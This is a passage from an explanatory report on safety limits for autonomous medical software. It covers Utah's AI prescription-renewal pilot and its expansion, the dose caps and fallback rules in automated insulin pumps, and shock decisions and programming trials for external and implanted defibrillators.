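A drug was either on the original formulary or off it. The memorandum kept that approach for flecainide. For the other drugs, the office added conditions on what the patient reports, what the record contains and how recently a physician saw the patient.

Blood thinners show how the conditions work together. Before each refill, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and other signs of bleeding, including symptoms that could point to bleeding in the brain. It would also ask whether the patient had recently started taking aspirin or a similar painkiller, or had a recent or upcoming invasive procedure. A single yes would send the case to a physician, and an auditor could check the log to see whether the software had followed that rule.

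Patients can report bruises, but they can't feel their kidney function decline, so the office added laboratory results and physician visits to the questions.

The steroid rule deals with a different weakness. The formulary listed drugs by name, so the same entry covered a patient on a short course of prednisone and someone who takes it every day for a chronic disease. Doctors often prescribe a steroid for a week or two in falling doses and intend the treatment to end there. The patient still has a genuine bottle and a genuine prescription in the pharmacy database, so she could pass both checks and ask to renew a course that was supposed to be over.

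Some of the new wording is still imprecise. The office did not define "current" laboratory results. A blood test "within 30 days of the first refill" could be done before or after it, and a test done afterwards can't prevent an unsafe first refill.

The changes also followed the complaints rather than a general principle. The office proposed no test for metformin, lisinopril or levothyroxine, though doctors use blood tests to monitor all three. A general rule, such as requiring recent results for any drug whose dose depends on them, would have covered those drugs too.

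The state's later slides show that it acted on at least some of the memorandum's proposals. They list one drug removed from the formulary, clearer procedures for "certain drugs", and improved requirements for health records and continuity of care.

### Data the software cannot see

The memorandum also addressed the broader complaint that Doctronic renews prescriptions without seeing the patient's medical record. The office considered three options.

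- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment on her first or second visit to the service.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of those steps. The patient could decline both, and the software would record her reason.
- Option C would leave the existing terms alone.

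The office recommended Option B. It worried that Option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate and between 9.7% and about 25% of adults nationally. It also wanted to learn why patients decline to share their records. The first concern is weaker than it seems, because patients without a regular doctor could still take the free appointment under Option A. Option A would exclude only those who have no retrievable record and also turn down the appointment.

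Critics argue that the software needs access to medical records because its escalation rules depend on them. In an August 2026 article in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and note that public materials do not show that Doctronic's software can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

Suppose the woman taking lisinopril had a blood test last month that showed dangerously high potassium, and the clinic has not yet reached her. She tells the software she feels well and nothing has changed. The photograph of her bottle matches the pharmacy record, and her answers contain no contradictions or warning signs. Every escalation rule in the contract could work as written, and the software would still renew the prescription. Better reasoning or a lower threshold for caution wouldn't help much,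 because none of the information the software has suggests a problem.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answers that ordinary refills often lack the same data. By 2021, 96% of acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records, but those records often fail to follow patients from one provider to another. Telehealth companies have for years renewed long-term drugs without seeing a patient's earlier records, and emergency doctors and pharmacists often work without them too. The office argues that requiring full records would hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

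That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that either kind of refill is safe. The office concedes that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because patients who choose the service may differ from other patients.

The pilot's results also suggest that doctors may notice missing information that the software does not detect, even when they can't see that information either. The physicians asked for more information in 9% of the cases that the software was ready to renew. TechTarget gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example. The second physician thought most of those requests were unnecessary, so 9% probably overstates the problem. The software also detected some gaps, since it escalated some cases because they needed new laboratory work.

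This suggests a partial answer to Jaiswal and colleagues. Software can't react to a potassium result it can't see, but it can follow a rule to escalate whenever no recent result is on file. The proposed limits for blood thinners work this way. Under Option B, a woman taking apixaban may decline to share her record, but these limits would deny her a renewal without current laboratory results from somewhere, so the voluntary option is close to compulsory for her. The office could have applied the same rule to other drugs that need monitoring and kept Option B for the rest.

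### When a drug should stop

Gerke and colleagues, in a 2026 article in the New England Journal of Medicine excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, worry about renewals with no defined end point, a concern that full records would not settle. An appointment lets a doctor and patient discuss whether the patient still needs a drug, which matters for people who take many. The software may never escalate the case of a patient who is doing well on a drug she no longer needs.

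Gerke and colleagues accept that automated refill programmes have helped people keep taking drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They consider autonomous renewal unsuitable for drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and for patients whose condition could change quickly. The second exclusion is harder to enforce with a formulary, which lists drugs but does not show a patient's condition. Lisinopril, for example, may be low-risk for most people but not for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

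The potential benefit is also less certain than it appears from the company's figures. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. He attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, counting patients who can't afford their drugs. A quicker renewal doesn't lower the price of a drug. It might help people whose prescriptions have run out, but the state had planned to measure such outcomes only in later phases.

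Gerke and colleagues also argue that the software is probably a medical device under federal law and that Utah can't waive federal rules on who may prescribe. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticized the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary published in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she found little information about how well the software performs and no plan for an independent evaluation after launch. She also feared that patients who renew prescriptions without a visit would miss preventive care.

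In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello describes most of the roughly 190 drugs on the list as low risk. She is more concerned about scope creep. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start. One approved use can also lead quickly to others that nobody had in mind.

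In October 2026, seven months after her article, Utah went well beyond renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce announced a healthcare branch of the state's AI initiative, new pilots and partnerships with outside evaluators. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as the companies with pilots. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined.

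The acne pilot is the biggest change, since both earlier agreements barred the software from starting a drug. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that Utah has now authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, the first state-regulated path of its kind, although doctors must still review every case. If they review each case before the prescription goes out, the software is decision support and the change is smaller than it appears. However, Doctronic's renewals also started with review beforehand, under a contract that planned to move it to afterwards. The choice of drugs will also matter, because acne treatments range from mild creams to isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

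The state has partly addressed Mello's complaint about evaluation. It had begun an independent review of Doctronic's results before the expansion, and its slides list her as a member of its new healthcare AI advisory group. But it also has much more to review. In the slides, the state asks the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) invites healthcare professionals to join a roster for the same work.

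Doctronic wants to expand too. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system has proved safe, and that the company has talked to regulators in Arizona. In mid-November 2026, Nonalgorithmic reported that Utah was only then reviewing Doctronic's own figures, and was relying on 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

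## How are insulin-dosing algorithms kept within safe limits?

An automated insulin pump can change the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, while Doctronic's software decides about a given patient once a month at most. The pump's makers therefore have to build in almost all the limits beforehand. US regulators approved the first of these pumps in 2016, so the pumps have a much longer record than the Utah pilot.

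People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose (sugar) in the blood. Too little insulin raises glucose and can make the blood dangerously acidic within hours (diabetic ketoacidosis). Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and death. Because either error can kill, switching the pump off is not a safe response to a fault. Utah's refill software can pass a doubtful case to a physician while the patient finishes her pills, but a pump has to keep delivering some insulin.

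### One turn of the loop

Control-IQ, which runs on a pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, is a typical closed loop. It works in four steps:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The software predicts what the sensor will read in 30 minutes.
3. It compares the prediction with a target range and raises, lowers or stops the steady flow of background insulin, called basal insulin. If the prediction is high enough, it also gives a bolus, a larger dose delivered at once.
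4. The next reading, five minutes later, shows where glucose has gone, and the cycle repeats.

New glucose readings let the software correct many of its own mistakes, but only slowly, because a dose of insulin keeps working for hours and the pump cannot take it back. If the software has given too much, it can only stop giving more and alert the user, who has to eat some sugar.

Control-IQ is a hybrid closed loop because the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal and request a bolus to cover it. A clinician helps choose settings such as the correction factor, an estimate of how far one unit of insulin will lower the user's glucose.

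### The limits in one pump

Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) gives the thresholds below, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). People with diabetes generally try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180.

| Predicted glucose at which the software acts | Ordinary use | Sleep setting | Exercise setting |
|---|---|---|---|
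| Stops basal insulin | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Reduces basal insulin | 112.5 | 112.5 | 140 |
| Increases basal insulin | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| Gives an automatic correction bolus | 180 | Never | 180 |

Users can switch between the three settings but cannot change their values. The low-glucose threshold applies to predicted glucose, so the pump can stop basal insulin while the person's glucose is still normal. Stopping early matters because insulin already delivered keeps lowering glucose.

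A separate ceiling limits how fast the pump can deliver basal insulin. The software calculates this ceiling from the correction factor, the person's usual daily insulin total and the amount of insulin still active in the body. Once delivery reaches the ceiling, it stays there even if the predicted glucose keeps rising.

The tightest limits apply to automatic corrections, the largest doses the software can give on its own. The software calculates the dose that should bring glucose down to 110, then delivers only 60% of it, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's quick reference sheet, *Control-IQ Technology*. No automatic correction can exceed 6 units. The software also waits at least an hour after any other bolus, so that doses do not build up before the first has taken effect. The user can cancel a correction during delivery, but the pump neither beeps nor vibrates when one starts, which means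 many users will not know that a correction is under way.

Other makers chose different limits. The US association of diabetes educators compares five systems (ADCES, 2026). Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can give an automatic correction as often as every five minutes once glucose passes 120 mg/dL. The Omnipod 5 gives no automatic corrections, but it can raise basal insulin to four times its usual rate. Each company limits some combination of the size, frequency and type of dose, and there is no standard figure for any of them.

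Users can also get around these limits. ADCES warns users of the 780G not to enter "fake carbs", or meals they have not eaten, to make the pump give more insulin. The software cannot check whether a user has eaten, so a cap on automatic doses does little to restrain someone who is impatient to lower a high reading.

### What happens if the sensor reads far too high?

A common starting rule, which appears in Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor Optimizer*, divides 1,700 by the units of insulin a person uses each day to get the correction factor, the amount one unit should lower their glucose. For a man who uses 68 units a day, that is 25 mg/dL.

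A patient's true glucose is 110, which is the software's target, but his faulty sensor reads a steady 400, so the software predicts 400 in half an hour. He has no insulin still active from an earlier bolus.

| Rule | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped formula | (400 − 110) ÷ 25 | 11.6 units |
| Control-IQ's 60% rule | 0.6 × 11.6 | 7.0 units |
| Control-IQ's 6-unit cap | The smaller of 7.0 and 6 | 6.0 units |

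He needed no correction. By the same arithmetic, 11.6 units would lower his glucose by 290 and 6 units would lower it by 150, which is still more than his current level. The limits roughly halve the overdose, so he needs about half as much sugar to counteract it, but he could still become severely hypoglycaemic if he doesn't notice.

The 60% rule limits doses more than the cap does. For a child who uses 10 units a day, the correction factor is 170. The uncapped formula would give 1.7 units and the 60% rule gives 1.0, so the cap has no effect. That dose could still lower the child's glucose by about 174. With a false reading of 400, the cap reduces the dose only for people who use more than about 59 units a day.

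If the sensor's readings stay wrong, the software could give another correction an hour later. The low-glucose stop would not prevent this, because it relies on the same sensor. All the thresholds in the first table share this weakness. Similarly, Utah's escalation rules could not respond to a blood test that the software never received.

The sleep setting offers some protection. If the same false reading occurred at night, the pump would raise basal insulin but give no correction bolus, so the software could not give its largest dose when the user is least likely to notice a mistake.

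Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, makes the glucose sensor read higher than the true level. The software can't detect this error, so Tandem Diabetes Care tells people who take the drug not to use Control-IQ. That works only if the patient or the prescriber knows about the rule.

### How well the limits worked in trials

The main trial of Control-IQ compared it with a pump and glucose sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically (Brown, Kovatchev and Beck, 2019). *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested the iLet, a system that needs much less human input. The user enters only a body weight at the start, then announces each meal as "usual", "more" or "less". The software chooses every dose, and the user cannot change a dose or add insulin by hand.

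| | Control-IQ | Bionic pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| People with type 1 diabetes | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 326, aged 6 to 79 |
| Automated group and comparison group | 112 and 56 | 219 and 107 |
| Length | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Comparison | Pump and sensor without automation | Usual insulin treatment plus a sensor |
| Extra time between 70 and 180 | 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day | 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day |
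| Difference in glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average glucose over recent months | 0.33 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | None in either group | 17.7 events per 100 person-years, against 10.8 |

The two systems may not be equally good despite their matching gains in time in range, because they were tested against different treatments. In the bionic pancreas trial, 30% of the comparison group already used a hybrid closed loop, whereas the comparison pumps in the Control-IQ trial could not stop insulin in response to a predicted low in glucose.

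Control-IQ's limits worked well. Its users spent 13 fewer minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL than the comparison group, even though the software was also lowering their high readings. The improvement in time in the target range was greatest in the early morning. At 5 a.m., the median was 89% with Control-IQ and 62% without it.

None of the 112 people using Control-IQ had severe hypoglycaemia, which is encouraging, but together they contributed only about 56 person-years. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about five events per 100 person-years.

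The bionic pancreas result is harder to interpret because there were so few severe episodes. The rates correspond to roughly ten in the automated group and three in the other, which had half as many people. Russell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but a trial with so few events could have missed a substantial increase in risk. The sensor data were more reassuring, since both groups spent almost the same small share of time with glucose below 54, a level doctors consider seriously low.

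Both trials had technical problems. In March 2019, Brown and colleagues suspended Control-IQ after finding a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give an unwarranted bolus when delivery restarted. The suspension affected 33 patients for up to four weeks, until they received an update at home. Nobody suffered a serious adverse event. The researchers could be cautious because the pump could still deliver insulin without the automation.

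Control-IQ users also reported 17 adverse events, compared with two in the comparison group. Most involved high glucose after a failure of the infusion set, the tubing and small needle or soft tube that carry insulin under the skin. One patient developed ketoacidosis after such a failure. Brown and colleagues suspect the imbalance is due to stricter reporting rules for an experimental pump, because high ketone readings, a sign of too little insulin, were no more common with Control-IQ.

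### The MiniMed 670G and the cost of handing back control

The first hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, had cautious rules for ending automation. If sensor data went missing or looked unreliable, or if delivery stayed at its maximum or minimum for hours, the pump sounded an alarm and could return to manual mode. It then delivered basal insulin at pre-set rates until the user restarted the automation, which often required a fingerprick blood test.

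Each of these rules has a sensible purpose. Hours of maximum delivery, for example, may mean that the tubing has come loose and no insulin is reaching the body, but they may also mean that the person has a cold or ate a large pizza. In that case, an exit removes the automation when glucose is high and the person could use the help.

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina et al., 2019) reports on children and adults who started on the 670G at a clinic between May 2017 and May 2018. Of the 84 who enrolled, nearly half had stopped using automatic mode within a year. Those who used it more had better glucose control, although people who manage their diabetes well may also find it easier to keep automatic mode running. Alarms and sensor calibration were major concerns for patients.

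Some people stopped using automation permanently, partly because of a rule meant to interrupt it for an hour or two. Medtronic could have tested each exit rule and found that it made the next few hours safer, but that test would have missed the harm to patients who quit because they were tired of the alarms.

Later systems interrupt less. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a 2021 review, describes a trial in which the 670G's successor produced fewer alerts. By July 2026, according to ADCES, the five systems handled lost sensor data as follows:

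| System | When readings stop | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Fixed basal rate set by the algorithm, then manual mode if the user does not enter a blood reading in time | After an exit to manual mode, the user must enter a blood reading |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Manual mode after about 20 minutes | Automatically, when readings resume |
| Omnipod 5 | Fixed basal rate after 20 minutes, never manual mode | Automatically, when readings resume |
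| twiist | Pre-set basal rates within 30 minutes | Automatically, when readings resume |
| iLet | Doses based on blood readings that the user enters, for up to 72 hours | When the sensor reconnects |

Most of these pumps still stop adjusting insulin when they have no data to justify an adjustment, but the user now has less to do. In four of the five, automation resumes without user action when a lost signal returns.

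After a long suspension of insulin, the Omnipod 5 switches to a fixed rate until the user clears an alarm. This rate delivers no more than the user's pre-programmed basal insulin, according to an FDA summary published by Innolitics. After a long spell at maximum delivery, the system prompts the user to check the sensor and look for a cause of the high glucose, but automated delivery continues.

The iLet has the fewest fallback options. Its users never program basal rates, so it has no manual mode, and it stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without a sensor. The screen then shows recent daily doses, which can help someone work out injections. ADCES calls a backup plan vital. When a system that needs less daily input stops, its users can have more to do and less practice doing it.

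People now keep the automation running for more of the time than they did with the 670G. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed 9,451 people and found that the median user had the automation running 94.2% of the time over a year. But the analysis included only people with at least 12 months of data, so it would have missed many who gave up early.

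Better sensors have also helped. In the study reported in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, families were told to test blood glucose four to six times a day and to calibrate the sensor when prompted. In the Control-IQ trial, the median patient tested about once every five days.

### What the FDA requires

In December 2019 the FDA created a new category for dosing software that can work with sensors and pumps from different makers, and Control-IQ was the first product in it. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out "special controls", the conditions that every product in the category must meet. A later product can reach the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already there.

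The special controls contain no maximum dose, glucose target or time limit. Each company proposes its own numbers and has to support them with clinical data from the people who will use the device. The FDA instead specifies what the whole system must be able to do:

- The software may take readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that meet the FDA's standards for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
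- Treatment must remain safe when devices lose contact with each other and when they reconnect.
- The software must keep working safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- It must log its commands, faults, alarms and lost connections, so that someone can reconstruct what happened.
- The company must test whether ordinary users can operate the system safely, and must have a training plan for users and clinicians.
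- The label must rule out use in children except where evidence supports it, and must name any group for whom the device is unsafe.

The companies that make the sensor, pump and software must also agree in advance who will handle complaints and investigate faults. Otherwise, if a patient's glucose falls too low overnight, each company could blame the others.

In a 2019 notice quoted by MobiHealthNews, the FDA warned that even with these conditions in place, wrong calculations, wrong commands and delayed insulin "can still occur", and that lost connections and security flaws could also cause harm. The agency has continued to clear such software, including a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025 and, in February 2026, Medtronic software that responds to predicted low glucose.

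Several recalls show why the conditions cover more than the dosing formula. Medtronic recalled pumps, including the 670G, because a damaged ring could fail to hold the insulin cartridge in place. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, whatever dose the software had calculated. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the pump's battery until the pump shut down. In 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods, which would lead a closed loop to withhold insulin from someone who needed it.

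A cap on the calculated dose would not have prevented any of these faults. The cartridge fault changed the dose after the software issued its command, the app fault cut off the power, and the sensor fault led to too little insulin.

### Opening the pumps to more patients

Companies extended eligibility in steps, usually after studying the people they wanted to add. The FDA approved Medtronic's 670G pump in September 2016 for people aged 14 and over. Medtronic then tested it for three months in 111 children aged 7 to 13, who each needed at least 8 units of insulin a day and had an adult nearby overnight. The study had no comparison group, so it could reveal obvious dangers but not show whether the pump was safer than ordinary treatment.

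Control-IQ was extended to younger children through randomised trials, one of which compared 68 children aged 2 to 6 who used the system with 34 who did not. As summarised in *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation*, time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% over 13 weeks with Control-IQ and barely changed without it. There were two cases of severe hypoglycaemia with the system and one without, the same proportion of each group. There was also one case of ketoacidosis with the system.

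The current version, Control-IQ+, is authorised for people with type 1 diabetes from the age of two and for adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond poorly to it. The minimum daily dose has fallen from 10 units to 5, and the minimum weight from 55 pounds to 20. Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+* reports that the maximum daily dose rose from 100 units to 200. The lower minimum dose matters because a small dosing error has a larger effect on a small child. By the 1,700 rule, one unit lowers glucose by 170 mg/dL in a child who uses 10 units a day and by 340 mg/dL in one who uses 5.

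In 2023, Tandem's reference sheet listed pregnant women among the people for whom Control-IQ was not indicated. The FDA lifted that restriction for women with type 1 diabetes in April 2026, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026). The supporting trial randomly assigned 91 pregnant women in Canada and Australia to either Control-IQ or their existing treatment plus a sensor.

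Tandem did not change the software for pregnant women. Glucose targets are lower in pregnancy, and the trial aimed for 63 to 140 mg/dL, so the women mostly kept the pump on its sleep setting, which has the lowest target range. As pregnancy progressed, they also moved to more aggressive settings for basal insulin, meals and corrections. The evidence therefore supports using the pump this way, and the women and their clinicians have to manage the settings themselves. The authorisation also requires a sensor suitable for use in pregnancy.

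Doctors sometimes prescribed Control-IQ for other forms of diabetes while it was still authorised only for type 1. In Breton and Kovatchev's data, which ran to February 2021, 17% of users, or about 1,600 people, had type 2 or another form. US doctors may prescribe a device outside its indications for use if they judge it appropriate, so a company that needs a firm limit has to put it in the software. Tandem did this by making the pump reject a weight or daily dose outside the permitted range.

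Software may also be able to take over more of the insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that needs no meal boluses. In a crossover trial, 26 adults used the system for eight weeks and standard insulin treatment for another eight, and they spent more time in their target glucose range with the automated system. Most had been well above target beforehand, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

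### Adjusting doses between visits

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day. To find the right dose, a process called titration, it is raised or lowered every few days according to blood readings. Clinics often adjust it only at appointments, which may be months apart. Hodish (2018), in *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*, argues that insulin needs change constantly, so treatment fails without frequent adjustment. Hodish works for Hygieia, which makes a dose-adjusting system called d-Nav, but the argument also fits experience with pumps.

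With titration software, a clinician chooses the treatment and sets the limits, and the software changes the dose between visits. These decisions are autonomous too, but they happen over days. The patient injects the insulin herself, so she can refuse a dose that looks wrong.

Bergenstal and colleagues tested d-Nav in a randomised trial published in the Lancet in 2019. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Education and Management* describes how the system used glucose readings and records of past doses to tell patients how much insulin to take next. Patients with and without d-Nav had support from health professionals. Over six months, glycated haemoglobin fell by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and by 0.3 points without it, and low-glucose episodes were about equally frequent in both groups.

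Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tried the same approach with a voice assistant. They randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the assistant or to standard care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with standard care. Patients with the assistant also had better insulin adherence, at 83% compared with 50%. Regular conversations may have helped as much as the dosing rules did, and the trial was far too small to show how often the software would cause dangerously low blood sugar.

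The patient's power to refuse also has a drawback. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of a mealtime dose calculator that adapts to each person with type 1 diabetes. Patients accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator, and they reduced its suggested doses by more. The adaptive calculator did not improve their glucose control. The trial could not show whether it gave poor advice that patients were right to distrust or good advice that they didn't follow closely enough to benefit from.

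## What happened when machines were allowed to give shocks and sedatives?

Someone in cardiac arrest is unconscious and cannot refuse a treatment that looks wrong, as a patient can with an insulin dose. Without help they will die within minutes, and often the only effective treatment is an electric shock. For decades, software has decided whether to give one. The best-known sedation machine lasted about 17 months on the US market, even though sedation seems like a gentler task.

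### How a public defibrillator reads a heart

Many airports and gyms keep an automated external defibrillator (AED) on the wall. A bystander sticks its two pads to a patient's chest, and the pads record the heart's electrical activity. The software checks for two rhythms that a shock can end. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump no blood. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat too fast to fill properly.

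Algorithms differ, but a typical one works through a few seconds of signal in three steps:

1. It measures how much electrical activity there is. If the line is nearly flat, it advises no shock, because a shock can't restart a heart with no electrical activity.
2. It looks for separate heartbeats. A disorderly wave without clear beats suggests fibrillation.
3. If it finds clear beats, it measures their speed and shape. Very fast, wide beats suggest ventricular tachycardia.

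Some automated external defibrillators deliver the shock themselves, while others prompt a bystander to press a button. In both types, the software decides whether a shock is needed. The bystander usually can't read the heart's rhythm, and the button does nothing if the software has decided against a shock.

The American Heart Association sets minimum accuracy standards, which *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* lists as follows:

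| Rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (strong) ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Sensitivity above 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Sensitivity above 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Specificity above 99% |
| Other rhythms that should not be shocked | No shock | Specificity above 95% |

The standard is strictest for normal rhythm because a frightened bystander may attach the pads to someone who has only fainted, and a shock can send a healthy heart into fibrillation. Missing a real fibrillation delays the shock, and some patients die as a result, but the AED can still detect it later because it checks again every couple of minutes, with the bystander continuing chest compressions in between.

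High specificity also matters because most of the rhythms an AED sees should not be shocked. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrest in children, checked 1,600 short recordings, of which only 85 showed a shockable rhythm. The software missed nine of those and wrongly advised a shock for three of the other 1,515, so 76 of the 79 shocks it advised were correct. With a specificity of 95%, it would have advised about 76 wrong shocks, as many as the correct ones. It did not advise a shock for any of the 114 recordings of normal rhythm. Seven of the nine misses were weak fibrillation or rapid tachycardia, which are harder to recognise.

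Chest compressions distort the signal an AED reads, and Ayala, Irusta and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* that existing methods of analysing the rhythm during compressions still gave too many false alarms. To avoid these, rescuers had to stop compressions while the AED analysed the rhythm, and such interruptions make a shock less likely to work. Newer software begins its analysis during compressions and needs only a five-second pause. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports that it had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% in real emergencies.

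### The Public Access Defibrillation trial

An automated external defibrillator (AED) with accurate software can save someone only if a person nearby uses it. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom and Ornato, 2004) reports a large trial of whether volunteers could use AEDs well. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Public Access Defibrillation Trial* (2010), researchers randomly assigned 993 places in the US and Canada, including shopping areas, recreation centres and apartment buildings, to one of two programmes. Volunteers in both programmes learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and those in one also had an AED. More than 19,000 volunteers took part.

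*Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) Community Trial*, a summary by the NHLBI, the US heart institute that ran the study, reports that 30 people survived among 128 cardiac arrests in places with AEDs, compared with 15 among 107 in places without them. AEDs doubled the number of survivors, though Hallstrom and Ornato give a wide confidence interval, from 1.07 to 3.77 times as many. The share of patients who survived rose less, from 14% to 23%, because the places with AEDs also recorded more arrests.

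The limits on the software held, with no accidental shocks to volunteers and no unnecessary shocks to patients. But survival was worse in homes. Apartment buildings had 29% of the treatable arrests and only two of the 45 survivors, probably because fewer people witness a collapse at home, which no rhythm algorithm can fix. The volunteers had also trained for an organised response, so the trial is weaker evidence of how untrained passers-by would do.

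### The implanted defibrillator

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin with a wire in the heart, and it automatically chooses and delivers treatment. It has two main treatments. One is antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can interrupt a fast rhythm, usually without pain. The other is a shock, which is very painful for someone who is awake.

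A doctor sets the limits of an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) in advance. The two most important are a heart rate and a delay. The ICD treats a rhythm only if it is faster than the set rate and lasts longer than the set delay. Exercise can also make a heart race, as can atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers that ICDs are not meant to treat. ICDs have other ways to tell these rhythms from dangerous ones, but they make mistakes. With a lower rate or a shorter delay, an ICD treats more of the dangerous rhythms but also more of the harmless ones.

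For years most doctors chose quick treatment, since a delay could be fatal if the rhythm was fibrillation. But there was little evidence for any particular setting. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) notes that the trials that established ICDs used different settings.

### MADIT-RIT, a randomised test of a limit

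Moss, Schuger, Beck and colleagues published MADIT-RIT in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three sets of limits and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients had an ICD as a precaution because they were at high risk of a dangerous rhythm.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
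| At 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| At 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Had an inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had an appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

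One second at 200 beats a minute is only about three heartbeats. Both settings with longer delays cut inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters or more, the result the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

The drop in deaths is large but less certain. After allowing for differences in follow-up, the risk of death was 55% lower with high-rate settings than with conventional ones (confidence interval 15% to 76%). It was 44% lower with delayed settings, but that interval just included no difference. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial. Waiting did not appear to increase deaths, but the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the mortality result hypothesis-generating.

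The fall in appropriate treatment may be the most useful finding for anyone setting limits elsewhere. "Appropriate" meant that the ICD had correctly identified a fast rhythm from the lower chambers. Because patients were assigned at random, all three groups should have had such rhythms about equally often, yet far fewer patients needed treatment when the device waited. The American College of Cardiology notes that many of the slower ones stop by themselves. An expert who checked the conventional devices' decisions one at a time would have agreed with many treatments that the patient didn't need. Concordance, the main measure in Utah's pilots, has the same limitation. Only a comparison of different limits showed that the software was acting too soon.

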